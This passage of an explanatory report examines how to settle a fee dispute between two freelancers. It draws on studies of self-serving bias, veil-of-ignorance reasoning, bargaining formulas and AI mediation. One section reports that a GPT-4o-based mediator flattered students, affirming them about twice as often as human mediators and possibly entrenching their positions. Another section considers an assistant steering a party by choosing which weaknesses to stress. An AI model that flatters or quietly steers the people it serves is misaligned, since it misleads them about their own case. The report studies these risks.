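| Average rounds of bargaining (impasse counts as seven) | 4.08 | 2.39 |
| Average legal fees per pair | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between predicted awards | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Nine of the 26 pairs that did not do the exercise ended in impasse, compared with one of the 23 that did. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = .01), though the estimate of its size rests on ten failed negotiations. The remaining gap of $4,676 was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

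It is harder to know which part of the exercise was responsible for the effect. The instructions also told plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and told defendants that awards are often higher, so a student could have adjusted her prediction without thinking about the evidence. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) prints a longer version of the instructions, which also described the bias and warned that pairs with very different ideas of a fair settlement are more likely to end up in court. Since telling disputants about the bias had not helped by itself, the list probably mattered, but the experiment didn't test it alone.

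Besides correcting predictions, the exercise may have made people readier to compromise even when they still disagreed. Babcock and colleagues found that among pairs who didn't do it, those whose predictions were further apart took longer to settle, but they found no such relationship among pairs who did. Perhaps someone who has just written down four problems with her own case holds her prediction less firmly.

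Other sources report a small effect or none. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, which quotes Loewenstein on this research, reports that listing the holes in one's case "helped a bit". Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study in which the method did not reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers with real cases. Its researchers suspected that people with more invested in a case are harder to sway. Ana has spent 60 hours on the job, so she may be more like those lawyers than like a student who learned of the motorcyclist's case half an hour ago.

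### Predicting a judge and deciding what is fair

Stark and Milyavsky ran a much larger version of the exercise with 468 students from 12 American law schools, who acted as lawyers for the two sides. The researchers raised all the sums by half to allow for inflation, which made the judge's award $45,840. They also changed one question. Earlier experiments had asked what a neutral third party would consider fair, which mixes a person's own view with a guess about somebody else's. Stark and Milyavsky asked the students what they themselves would consider fair, whatever the judge had awarded.

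Without the exercise, the plaintiffs' lawyers predicted awards $8,172 higher than the defendants' lawyers did, and the settlements they considered fair were $16,351 higher. With the exercise, the difference in predictions disappeared. The plaintiffs' lawyers predicted awards $3,065 lower than the defendants' lawyers did, which could be chance. The difference in what they considered fair was almost the same, at $15,684.

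This is a serious problem for correcting judgement first. The published results of the 1997 experiment covered only the exercise's effect on predictions, so they did not show whether the students' ideas of fairness had changed. Stark and Milyavsky also note that, in the original 1993 lawsuit, a pair's disagreement about fairness predicted impasse even better than its disagreement about the award. The exercise may therefore not change the belief that matters more to whether a pair settles.

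One possible reason so many of the 1997 pairs settled is that a plaintiff who has become pessimistic about the judge will take less than she thinks she deserves, because she expects to do worse in court. That is a good reason to settle, but she hasn't settled on terms she finds fair, which was the appeal of the approach.

No judge will decide Ana and Ben's dispute, and they already know their fallbacks, so neither has to guess at an award. They disagree about what each of them deserves, and the exercise had almost no effect on that kind of question.

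Stark and Milyavsky mainly wanted to know whether some people are more prone to the bias than others. They gave the students a questionnaire on need for closure, which is how strongly someone prefers any definite answer to ambiguity. Students who scored higher were more biased. In predictions of the award, the bias was statistically detectable only among the 14 percent with the highest scores, but in judgements of fairness it was detectable in all but the lowest 11 percent. Stark and Milyavsky had expected students with a high need for closure to resist the exercise, but found no significant difference in how well it worked for them. A mediator therefore probably gains little by trying to guess which party is more closed-minded.

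### Why reminders to be neutral fail

An AI assistant could more easily ask Ana to be objective. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested such an instruction on 391 law students in his company law classes. In groups of three, they held a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading, with one student arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as a judge. Afterwards, each predicted who would win the real case. Half of those who argued for the government thought it would win, compared with 20 percent of those who argued for the defendant and 40 percent of the judges.

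Most of these students had learned their role no more than about 40 minutes earlier. One class had known for five days and was about equally biased. In two of the classes, half the students saw a message before predicting that reminded them they had been advocates and asked for their opinion as "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw it and 31 points among the others who had learned their roles in class. Only 51 of the advocates saw the message, so it could have had a moderate effect that Spamann failed to detect, but there is no sign that it came close to removing the bias.

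Other appeals to people's good intentions have done no better. Stark and Milyavsky cite an experiment in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers were biased even though they could earn €100 for an accurate prediction. In a 1984 study by Lord, Lepper and Preston, telling people to weigh evidence impartially did not reduce their bias, but telling them to consider the opposite of what they believed did. Spamann mentions another success, in which Schweizer had people estimate each input to a probability calculation separately and then showed them what their estimates implied.

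The methods that work give people a specific task that they can't do without looking at evidence they had neglected. A request to be neutral gives them no such task, so someone who already thinks she is neutral can agree to it and change nothing. But this doesn't explain every result. According to Scientific American, Loewenstein's group also had people write an essay on the other side's point of view, and that didn't work, although it must have required some attention to the other side's evidence. Perhaps this is because Ana could write an excellent essay on what Ben would say while believing none of it, but she can't list a weakness in her own claim without admitting it.

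The timing of the correction may also matter. Spamann's students argued first and predicted afterwards, and he suggests that people who assess a case before taking a side might form a more neutral view that lasts. If so, an assistant should ask Ana about the weaknesses of her case for $7,000 before helping her write a persuasive version of it.

### Seeing the dispute from the other side

Since listing weaknesses did so little to correct people's sense of fairness, Stark and Milyavsky suggest asking each party to imagine how the dispute looks to the other. They cite several studies in which this made people's ideas of fairness less self-centred. But one of those studies also measured how people then behaved, and that result was less encouraging.

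That study is *When perspective taking increases taking* (Epley, Caruso and Bazerman, 2006). Participants divided a scarce resource. According to the Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, half of them decided how much they could fairly take. The other half first thought about what would be fair for the others, then wrote down a fair amount for each party. Considering the others made people say that a smaller share was fair for themselves, but they then took more.

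The likely reason is suspicion. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (Caruso, Epley and Bazerman, 2006) argues that thinking about other people's point of view also makes us think about how selfishly they might behave, especially when we are competing with them. Ana might imagine the dispute from Ben's position, honestly conclude that $6,000 is enough for her, and then decide that Ben is sure to take whatever he can. So she opens at $8,000 to protect herself. A mediator who had asked her only what was fair would have wrongly concluded that the exercise had worked.

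Looking at the other side's contribution can also harden the original judgement. Separate experiments by Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) started from the idea that people who believe they have done more than their colleagues may feel even worse treated once they consider what the colleagues did. Ana knows that Ben worked 40 hours to her 60. If she thinks about how he found the client, she may picture a single phone call, because she wasn't there. It would probably be better for Ben to describe that work than for Ana to imagine it.

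A mediator might also be able to reduce the suspicion. If Ben has said in private that he would accept less than $6,000, the assistant could ask his permission to tell Ana that he is willing to compromise. She would then have less reason to defend herself against a grab that he isn't planning.

### Choosing before knowing one's place

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a more radical way to take self-interest out of judgements of fairness. In a thought experiment published in 1971, people choose the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. Even a selfish person must then care about every position, because she might end up in any of them.

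Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) turned the idea into a practical exercise in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. People first imagined that they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, and chose what they would selfishly want. They then gave their moral judgement of the same decision without imagining this. In one case, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Someone equally likely to be any of the six has a five in six chance of surviving if the man is pushed, and one in six if he isn't. People who had done the exercise first were more likely to approve of pushing.

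Calculating their chances of survival might change people's minds even if the odds they use aren't impartial. To test this, the researchers asked people to imagine a self-driving car that could spare nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. One group imagined having a nine in ten chance of being a pedestrian, which matches the numbers of people involved. Another group reasoned the same way with the odds reversed, so that they would probably be the passenger. The group with the impartial odds was more likely to approve of saving the nine.

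In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021) used a dilemma in which participants' age gave them a personal stake, which few people have in trolley problems. A hospital has one ventilator left, and a doctor must choose between a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Of participants aged 60 or over, 33 percent thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient, compared with 66 percent of those aged 18 to 30. Among people who had first imagined an equal chance of being either patient, 62 percent of each age group thought it acceptable.

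These participants all knew their own age, so the exercise can influence people who know which side they are on. But the group of older people who did it had only 37 members after the researchers excluded those who failed a comprehension check. With everyone included, the figure for older people was 55 percent. The ventilator was also hypothetical, so nobody risked losing one by being fair.

The method has a bigger problem with Ana and Ben, because every division of their fee adds up to the same $10,000. By contrast, saving the younger patient gains 55 years of life and saving the older one gains 15, so someone who could be either has a reason to prefer one choice. If Ana imagines an even chance of being herself or Ben, a split of $7,000 and $3,000 is worth $5,000 to her on average, and so is every other split. If she dislikes risk, she will choose $5,000 each. The exercise would therefore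 recommend an equal split regardless of the facts they are arguing about, which are the hours each worked and who found the client.

A mediator could get round this by asking about a rule instead of the money. Ana and Ben would each imagine starting a job with a partner, without knowing who will find the client and who will work longer, and say what rule they would want. They would probably want some reward for finding clients, since otherwise neither would bother to look. But they would still have to decide how large the reward should be, and Ana already knows that a smaller one would leave her more money, so she may sincerely conclude that clients are easy to find.

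Ideally, the two sides would have chosen the rule before the job. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, recruited 2,508 people for five studies of a game about harvesting trees. Participants played in groups of four, in which some positions had many more trees than others. Each player chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible for the group. In practice, the second rule meant helping players who were already well placed. In four of the five studies, players who didn't yet know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than players who did.

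The researchers then moved the players to new positions and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some players who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by that rule. Of those who had first chosen it without knowing their position, 66 percent kept to it, compared with 30 percent of those who had known. Among players who had chosen the largest total harvest, only about three in ten kept to that rule once it hurt them, whether or not they had known their position at the start.

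So people may keep a rule they adopted early even after learning that it costs them money, if they thought it fair to begin with. The wording of the rules may matter too. In the fifth study, one of the smaller ones, the rules were labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and not knowing one's position had no significant effect on the choice.

It is too late for Ana and Ben to consider the present fee without knowing which side they are on. Babcock and colleagues make the same point about accidents. Their students could read the file before learning which side they were on, but a real motorcyclist knows from the moment of the crash. But if Ana and Ben mean to work together again, an assistant could suggest that they agree on a finder's share now, while neither knows who will bring in the next client.

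### An AI that prepares each party alone

In principle, an AI is well placed to help people examine their own claims. It can talk to both parties privately at the same time and ask awkward questions without getting tired or embarrassed. But AI models also tend to side with whoever they are talking to, a tendency known as sycophancy. If an assistant tells both Ana and Ben that their concerns are valid, each could enter the negotiation more certain of their claims than before.

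Bergen and Kraus found signs of this in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (June 2026). They asked 38 students to prepare for a negotiation with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty students spent eight to ten minutes with an AI, and 18 with a professional human mediator. The AI used several copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. One estimated the student's preferences and mood, another wrote the messages, and another checked each message before the student saw it.

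The students' trust in the mediator and their confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The AI's average error in estimating what the students wanted was about a third smaller than the human mediators'. But 36.6 percent of the AI's messages affirmed the student in some way, compared with 18.9 percent of the human mediators' messages, and students often commented that the AI was too positive.

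Students rated the importance of each issue from one to five before and after the conversation. On average, the ratings rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus interpret this as students becoming more entrenched with the AI and more flexible with a human. The students who talked to the AI also felt better prepared to stay true to their principles. Neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly more ready to understand the other side.

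One exchange that Bergen and Kraus present as typical shows how this might happen. A student didn't want to dust or vacuum, and worried that the roommates would see this as avoiding work. The AI advised raising the concern openly, because that often makes people less defensive. This is sensible advice on how to present the demand, but a mediator trying to correct the student's judgement would have asked whether the roommates might have a point.

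Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers, and ask questions such as what would happen if a roommate saw things completely differently. They also made the checking stricter. The original checker had rejected only 2.6 percent of messages, probably because each friendly remark looked harmless by itself. The new one intervened on 22.2 percent. With 22 new students, affirmation fell to 16.8 percent of messages, slightly below the human rate.

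Bergen and Kraus report no importance ratings for the revised version, so it is unknown whether the students became less entrenched. The original difference could well be chance, since it comes from two groups of about 20. A higher rating also needn't be a more biased one, because a student may realise during the conversation that quiet hours matter a great deal to her, which is useful to know when making a trade-off. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the study can't show whether either version of the AI would have helped them settle.

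It does show that a developer can make an AI less flattering with fairly little effort. This may have a drawback, because trust rose less with the revised version and the rise was no longer statistically significant. With so few students, that too may be chance, but it would not be surprising if people were slower to like an assistant that keeps questioning them.

### Manipulation and sound claims

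Ana might object that she asked for help settling a dispute, and the assistant is trying to change her mind, perhaps because she would be easier to settle with if she were less confident. Even if its methods are gentle, it seems to treat her opinion as an obstacle.

The list of weaknesses can be defended against the charge of manipulation. Manipulation usually depends on concealment, but the 1997 instructions included the reason for the list, and the exercise still worked. Ana would write the list herself, from facts she already has, and could keep her figure if she found nothing that changed her mind. Babcock and colleagues add that neither the other party nor the judge sees the list, so nobody can use it against her.

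That last protection is weaker with an AI that serves both sides. The assistant that reads Ana's list of doubts about her claim may also draft a proposal for Ben. It would have to keep her list out of that work, and she would have to be able to trust that it had. The defence also weakens if the assistant adds weaknesses to her list. By choosing which ones to mention, and how often, it could push her claim down to any level without telling her anything false.

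A harder objection is that the exercise might lower a claim that was right. Spamann points out that a gap between two sides proves that at least one is biased, but not that both are. Suppose Ana had asked for only $6,000, her share under the split by hours, while Ben still wanted $6,000 for himself. Both conscientiously list the weaknesses in their own cases, come down to $5,000, and settle at once. If the split by hours was correct, the exercise has cost Ana $1,000 and rewarded Ben for exaggerating.

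Something like this may have happened in Stark and Milyavsky's experiment. Without the exercise, the defendants' lawyers predicted an average award of $43,300, close to the judge's $45,840. The group averages imply that those who did the exercise predicted just under $50,000, which was too high and slightly further from the judge's figure. The plaintiffs' lawyers predicted $51,500 without the exercise and roughly $46,000 with it, which was almost exactly right. These differences are small compared with the spread of the students' answers, so they don't establish that the exercise made the defendants' side less accurate. They still show that two sides can converge without both becoming more accurate.

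A defender of the method can reply that a sound claim has fewer weaknesses to list, so its owner should adjust less. This assumes that people adjust in proportion to the weaknesses they find, which neither experiment tested. The defender can also point out that Ana's sound claim to $6,000 is worth little if the talks fail and she gets $1,000. That is a good reason for Ana to compromise, but it would be just as good if her original judgement had been accurate.

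In a lawsuit, researchers can compare people's predictions with the award, but nobody has set an award for Ana and Ben. If Ana comes down to $5,000 after an hour with the assistant, the assistant can't tell whether her judgement has improved or she has given in, unless it has its own view of what she is owed.

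## The view that the mediator should compute a settlement from interests and fallbacks

To avoid judging what Ana is owed, the assistant could leave both claims out of the settlement. It would find out what each person wants and what each would get without a deal, put this into a formula, and propose the result. If Ana and Ben care only about money, the best-known formulas would all give Ana $4,500 and Ben $5,500.

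The argument for computing a settlement starts from the evidence of bias. If both parties' claims are biased, Ana's figure of $7,000 and Ben's of $6,000 mainly reflect which side each is on. A mediator that weighs the two figures rewards whichever party is more biased. A formula that uses neither figure avoids this, and it treats the parties alike, because their shares would swap if their circumstances did. If the mediator also chooses the formula before hearing about the dispute, neither party can accuse it of choosing a formula to help the other.

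This approach works best if claims contain little besides self-interest, which is doubtful. In the questionnaire about working hours, the average answers from both roles fell between the results of two sensible rules. Ana's figure is likewise a real argument about hours with something added, so a formula that leaves out her claim also leaves out the hours. The experiments don't show how much of a typical claim is worth keeping, since most of them measure the gap between two sides and not the merits of either.

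### Three bargaining solutions

Economists call a formula of this kind a bargaining solution. It picks one of the possible agreements, given the parties' fallbacks and their utilities, which are numbers for how much a person wants each outcome. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) used von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of deriving these numbers from choices between gambles. Suppose Ana likes draft A best and draft C least, and thinks draft B is as good as a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. If A counts as 1 and C as 0, then B counts as 0.6. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer, so Ana's 0.6 can't be meaningfully compared with a 0.6 of Ben's.

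Let *a* be Ana's gain in utility over her fallback and *b* be Ben's. Let *A* be the most Ana could gain if Ben got only his fallback, and *B* the most Ben could gain if Ana got only hers. The three main solutions, which Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defines side by side, are then:

| Solution | Agreement it picks | Axiom it gives up |
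|---|---|---|
| Nash | The one with the largest *a* × *b* | Monotonicity |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The best one at which *a*/*A* = *b*/*B* | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | The best one at which *a* = *b* | Scale invariance |

An axiom here is a condition that a reasonable rule should meet. All three solutions are symmetric, meaning that the parties gain equally if the possible gains look the same from both sides. They are also efficient in ordinary cases, meaning that no other agreement would be better for both parties. They differ on the axioms in the last column, and no solution meets all of them.

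Scale invariance means that changing the units of one person's utility must not change the agreement. This condition seems hard to give up because the units are arbitrary, but anyone who wants to equalise two people's gains has to assume that their units can be compared.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the rule would not have chosen must not change its choice. Suppose Ana's visa prevents her from accepting more than $5,000. The Nash solution still gives her $4,500, because it would not have chosen any of the lost options. Kalai-Smorodinsky cuts her share to $3,545. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that two people who would have agreed on $4,500 anyway should be willing to rule out other deals in advance. Someone who prefers Kalai-Smorodinsky can answer that, at $4,500, Ana would get 87.5 percent of the most she could now gain, while Ben would get only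 half of the most he could gain.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the independence axiom with monotonicity and proved that the resulting four axioms also lead to a single solution. Monotonicity means, roughly, that if a change lets Ben get more for any given amount Ana gets, and the most Ana could get stays the same, Ben must not end up worse off.

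The Nash solution can break this rule. Suppose that on another job Ana and Ben could each gain $3,000, or one could gain $4,000 and the other nothing, and they can also draw lots between deals. The Nash solution is $3,000 each. Then a new deal becomes available that would give Ana $4,000 and Ben $2,800. The product of their gains is larger under this deal, so it becomes the Nash solution, and Ben gets $200 less because their options improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give each an average of about $3,077, by drawing lots between the new deal and the one that gives Ben $4,000 and Ana nothing.

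### Settling the $10,000

Ana's fallback is $1,000 and Ben's is $2,000, so an agreement saves them $7,000 between them. If each dollar is worth the same to them as the last, all three solutions split this surplus equally. Ana gets $4,500 and Ben gets $5,500, each $3,500 more than their fallback. At that split the Nash product is 3,500 × 3,500, or 12.25 million. Moving $1,000 from Ben to Ana would lower it to 4,500 × 2,500, or 11.25 million.

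The solutions differ if Ana is cautious about risk. Suppose her utility is the square root of the dollars she gains, while Ben's is the dollars he gains. An even chance of gaining $7,000 or nothing is then worth as much to her as a sure $1,750, and as much to Ben as a sure $3,500.

Let *g* be Ana's gain in dollars. The Nash solution maximises √*g* × (7,000 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is a third of $7,000, so Ana gets about $3,333 and Ben gets $6,667. Kalai-Smorodinsky requires √(*g*/7,000) to equal (7,000 − *g*)/7,000, so *g* is about $2,674 and Ana gets $3,674. Her caution costs her $1,167 under the Nash solution and $826 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

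The egalitarian solution gives Ana $7,917, a strange result that comes from setting the square root of her gain equal to the number of dollars Ben gains. If the assistant multiplied all of Ana's utilities by 100, which changes nothing about what she wants, her share would fall to $3,253, because the egalitarian solution is not scale invariant. It is therefore usable only if somebody has already decided how to compare Ana's satisfaction with Ben's.

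It may seem unfair that Ana should get less for being cautious. The Nash solution has this effect partly because Nash was asking how much two highly rational people should expect to get from bargaining, and a person who fears an impasse can expect to settle for less. (Roth and Rothblum showed in 1982 that the effect can reverse if the agreement itself is a gamble.) Nash also called his results "fair bargains", but he justified symmetry by assuming that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining, not that they are equally deserving. A mediator who wants a fair settlement has no obvious reason to reproduce the advantage that bold people have in real negotiations, and can avoid it by measuring gains in dollars instead of utility.

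### Computing trade-offs

Formulas are more helpful when the parties have several things to exchange. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have nine objects between them and no money, and each values the objects on his own scale. Nash's rule selects the trade that makes the product of their gains largest. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, but the rule doesn't require deciding whether Bill's gain is greater than Jack's.

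Nine objects can be divided between two parties in only 512 ways, so a computer can check them all. It can also find swaps that the parties missed because they were arguing about who was right.

The facilitator's trade-off included public credit for Ana and the first chance at the client's next job for Ben. Each promise was worth $1,700 to the person receiving it and cost the other $200, so including both raises the surplus from $7,000 to $10,000. The Nash solution would again split the surplus equally, and Ana would still receive $4,500 of the fee and Ben $5,500. With the promises included, Ana's package would be worth $6,000 to her and Ben's $7,000 to him.

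But the facilitator's version, with the fee split the other way, gave each of them exactly what they think they are owed. Its Nash product is 24 million, against 25 million for the computed settlement, so a mediator following the formula would choose a deal that Ana considers unfair over one that both consider fair. If avoiding resentment matters, this is a disadvantage of leaving fairness claims out altogether.

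### Dividing by claims instead

A different branch of mathematics starts from the parties' claims. O'Neill (1982) and Aumann and Maschler (1985) studied how to divide an estate that is too small to pay every claim on it, as when a company goes bankrupt.

The simplest rule is to pay everyone the same fraction of what they claim. Ana and Ben claim $13,000 between them but have only $10,000 to divide, so each would get about 77 percent of their claim, which is $5,385 for Ana and $4,615 for Ben.

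Another rule comes from the Mishnah, the early part of the Talmud, in which two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second has in effect conceded the other half, so they split only the half that both claim, and the first gets three quarters and the second one quarter. Ana claims $7,000 and so concedes $3,000 to Ben, while Ben claims $6,000 and so concedes $4,000 to Ana. They split the remaining $3,000 equally, so Ana gets $5,500 and Ben gets $4,500. Aumann and Maschler proved that, for any number of claimants, exactly one division agrees with this rule for every pair.

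There is also a rule that pays everyone equally, except that nobody gets more than they claim. It gives Ana and Ben $5,000 each.

| Rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Contested garment | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| Proportional to claims | $5,385 | $4,615 |
| Equal awards up to the claim | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky or egalitarian, with money as utility | $4,500 | $5,500 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, with a cautious Ana | $3,674 | $6,326 |
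| Nash, with a cautious Ana | $3,333 | $6,667 |

Claims rules suit bankruptcy because a creditor can usually prove what the company owes. Ana and Ben chose their own figures, so two of these rules would give either of them more money for a higher figure, whether it came from sincere bias or deliberate exaggeration. Claims rules also don't account for fallbacks. If Ben could get $5,000 elsewhere, he would turn down the $4,500 he would get under the contested garment rule, and he would be right to if he cared only about money.

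### Each side prefers its own formula

Ana does best under the contested garment rule and Ben does best under Nash. If they have to choose a rule together, each will probably find the one that gives them more money more convincing, so their choice will be subject to the same bias that the rule was supposed to remove.

Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes this happening in a negotiation of his own. His company was dealing with one 2,000 times its size, which could buy ingredients so cheaply that working together would save $5 million. The larger company pointed out that the money would change the lives of the people at the smaller one, while it would hardly notice its own share. It therefore asked for 80 percent, so that both would gain about the same amount of satisfaction. Nalebuff's side replied that if the money mattered so little to the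 larger company, it could easily give up 80 percent. Both sides appealed to equality, but one meant equal gains and the other meant equal sacrifices. (The larger company eventually bought the smaller one.)

This is one anecdote from an interested party, and either argument could have been a tactic. But it fits the questionnaire on working hours, in which people tended to favour the principle that suited their role. Evidence about what people usually do also doesn't settle which principle is better. Nalebuff cites an experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which people dividing tokens came closer to equal sacrifice, and data from Roth and Malouf in which eight of nine results were at or near equal gain.

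Nalebuff looks for rules that give the same answer whether the parties count gains or sacrifices. He measures each party's utility on a scale from zero at its fallback to one at its ideal. Under his axioms, any such rule must give a result between those of Kalai-Smorodinsky and a rule that maximises the sum of the two utilities. If Ana is cautious, her share would be between $2,750 and $3,674. This narrows the choice, but the parties can still argue over a range of $924, and a party who dislikes the result can dispute the axioms.

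Rachmilevitch suggests using competing rules more modestly, to guarantee each party at least the lowest amount that any respectable rule would give it. If Ana complains about her share, Ben can answer that a legitimate rule would have given her less. If the only respectable rules were the contested garment rule and the Nash solution with money as utility, Ana and Ben would each be sure of $4,500. They would have $1,000 left to divide, whereas their original claims overlapped by $3,000. They would still have to agree on which rules are respectable, but that may be easier than agreeing on a single rule.

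The assistant's developer could also choose the rule for everyone in advance. Parties could then no longer pick the rule that suits their case, but they could still pick the assistant. For example, a company that usually has better alternatives than its customers would benefit from writing a Nash-based mediator into its contracts. Fixing the rule early works best if the parties don't yet know whom it will favour, as with the players in the harvest game who chose a rule before learning their positions.

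### Mediator.ai

Programs have suggested settlements for some time. Family Winner, a system for divorcing couples, has each person enter how much they value each item and then proposes how to divide the property. This requires people to put numbers on what they want, which is manageable for a car or a sofa but much harder for a clause about who may contact a client.

Mediator.ai, a service launched in April 2026, uses language models to get round this. Its founder, who posts as sanity, announced it on the technology forum Hacker News in *Show HN* (2026). The idea came from the founder's own prenuptial agreement. The founder found the meetings with a human mediator useful, but felt that no systematic process led from them to a final text. The Nash solution looked like such a process, but it needs a function that turns any set of terms into a utility, and even experts have trouble writing one.

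According to sanity, language models are also poor at producing utilities directly but good at comparing two things, and their comparisons can be used to estimate utilities. A model first interviews one party about what they want, and that party then invites the other to be interviewed too. A genetic algorithm then searches for an agreement, starting with a set of drafts. It scores each draft by how well it meets both parties' preferences, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats.

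Suppose the search uses the Nash product to compare two drafts, each scored for both parties on scales where zero is the fallback and one is the best they could hope for. The first draft is worth 0.6 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, and the second is worth 0.9 to Ana and 0.3 to Ben. The second has the higher total, but multiplying the scores penalises drafts that leave one party with little, so the search would keep the first, which has the higher product (0.30 against 0.27).

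Comparisons alone don't provide these numbers. If Ana prefers draft A to B and B to C, her order of preference is clear, but not whether she finds B nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. The Nash solution depends on that difference, so a system needs some way to estimate it. For instance, it could judge which gambles between drafts Ana would accept, or assume that a preference is strong when repeated comparisons always give the same result.

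All of this is the company's own description, and its launch post reports no test of whether the estimated utilities match what users want, whether users accept the drafts, or whether they are still content with them later. The closest evidence is Yang and Nyarko's experiment, in which the pairs already had a deal to fall back on.

The example on the service's home page concerned two partners who had agreed to share a bakery equally. One now wanted 70 percent and the other wanted to keep to the agreement. The proposed settlement was 60 to 40, with a way for the second partner to get back to half. Some readers complained that it split the difference and rewarded the partner who had asked for more. The founder replied that the other terms, such as a manager's salary and a buyout procedure, mattered more than the opening percentages. The founder may be right, but the example shows that a computed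 settlement can look just like a compromise between two demands to someone who can't see the calculation.

### Paying people for a strong fallback

Under all three solutions, if each party's utility is the money it receives, every extra dollar in Ben's fallback moves 50 cents from Ana to Ben. If another customer's offer to pay for his contacts raised his fallback to $4,000, his share would rise to $6,500 and Ana's would fall to $3,500, although neither would have done anything different on the job. Even the egalitarian solution rewards a better fallback. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) derives it partly from the requirement that a party's payoff must rise when its fallback does.

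A reader of sanity's launch post objected that the system seemed not to account for the power of someone who barely cares about something that matters a great deal to the other side, but who can block it. Ana's wish for public credit gives Ben this kind of power. If credit were the only thing they could add to the money, the Nash solution would lower her fee by $950 in exchange for it. Ben's cost would account for $200 of that, and the other $750 would be his price for agreeing. If Ana really did lead the project, she would be paying Ben to tell the truth about who led it.

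Another reader replied that the formula at least takes power into account. On this view, everyday fairness protects people from an armed robber only because a stronger third party, the state, will punish him. A third reader asked why anyone with an advantage would choose a mediator who reduced it.

These replies are good reasons never to offer Ben less than his fallback, since he would reject it. They don't show that his settlement should rise by half of any improvement in his fallback. The contested garment rule gives him $4,500 whether his fallback is $2,000 or $4,000, and in both cases he does better by accepting than by leaving. So a mediator can treat the fallback as a minimum without raising the offer when it improves. The question about volunteering is harder to answer, because if Ben expects to get $6,500 by bargaining directly with Ana, he may never go to a mediator who would offer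 him $4,500.

Threats need separate treatment because they can change the fallbacks. Suppose Ben threatens that, if the talks fail, he will tell the client Ana's work was poor, which would reduce her fallback to nothing. The formula would then give her $4,000 instead of $4,500. Nash's 1950 paper excludes such cases by assuming that neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. A mediator could keep that assumption by calculating fallbacks as if both parties would behave decently after an impasse, but it would then have to decide what counts as decent, which is a judgement about fairness.

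### Errors in the utilities

Nash assumed that each party can accurately compare its own desires and fully knows the other's tastes. These assumptions don't hold for Ana and Ben, so the assistant has to interview them to estimate what they want. Bergen and Kraus's AI estimated preferences better than professional mediators did, but those preferences were students' ratings of chores and quiet hours. A Nash calculation may also require an estimate of how each person feels about risk.

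If the model wrongly infers from Ana's hesitant answers that her utility follows the square root, the Nash solution gives her $3,333 instead of $4,500. Searching through many drafts makes errors worse, because the highest-scoring draft is often one the model has overrated.

The usual reply is that either party can reject the draft. This protects Ana from a result worse than her $1,000 fallback, but the draft gives her $3,333, which is much better, and she can't tell from it that a mistake has cost her $1,167. It would help more to show her the estimates of her preferences before the search begins and let her correct them, though she could then misreport her preferences on purpose.

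Ana's sense of fairness is also one of her preferences, so an accurate model of her has to include it. Suppose she would find any share below $5,000 so insulting that she would rather have no deal. Any deal must then give her between $5,000 and $8,000, the amount that would leave Ben with only his fallback. If the value of each additional dollar is constant, the Nash formula gives her $6,500. Her sincere bias has raised her share by $2,000, even though the formula was meant to exclude such claims.

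If the assistant leaves her feelings out of the calculation, it will offer $4,500 and she will refuse. If Ben would refuse anything below $5,500 for the same reason, no formula can produce a deal that both will sign. Computing a settlement therefore doesn't remove the bias. The mediator may still have to soften the parties' views of what is fair before using the formula, or persuade them to accept the formula before they see what it gives them.

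### Comparing what money means to two people

Suppose Ana needs the money for rent and Ben would save his share. Many people would think this a reason to give Ana more. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions cannot take it into account, because scale invariance rules out comparing how much a dollar matters to Ana with how much it matters to Ben. The egalitarian solution does make that comparison, but it gives Ana less. It equalises gains in satisfaction, so if each dollar does more for Ana, she needs fewer dollars to match Ben's gain. The larger company made the same argument for its 80 percent.

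A rule that maximised total satisfaction would instead give Ana most of the money. To choose between these rules, a mediator has to decide whether need, equal benefit or total benefit should count, which it can't do using economics.

Rachmilevitch offers a moral defence of scale invariance. He suggests that when two people divide something, neither should get a larger share merely because they want it more intensely. A practical defence is that Ana and Ben are each likely to believe they need the money more, so a mediator who let need count would invite another self-serving argument, about something even harder to check than hours of work.

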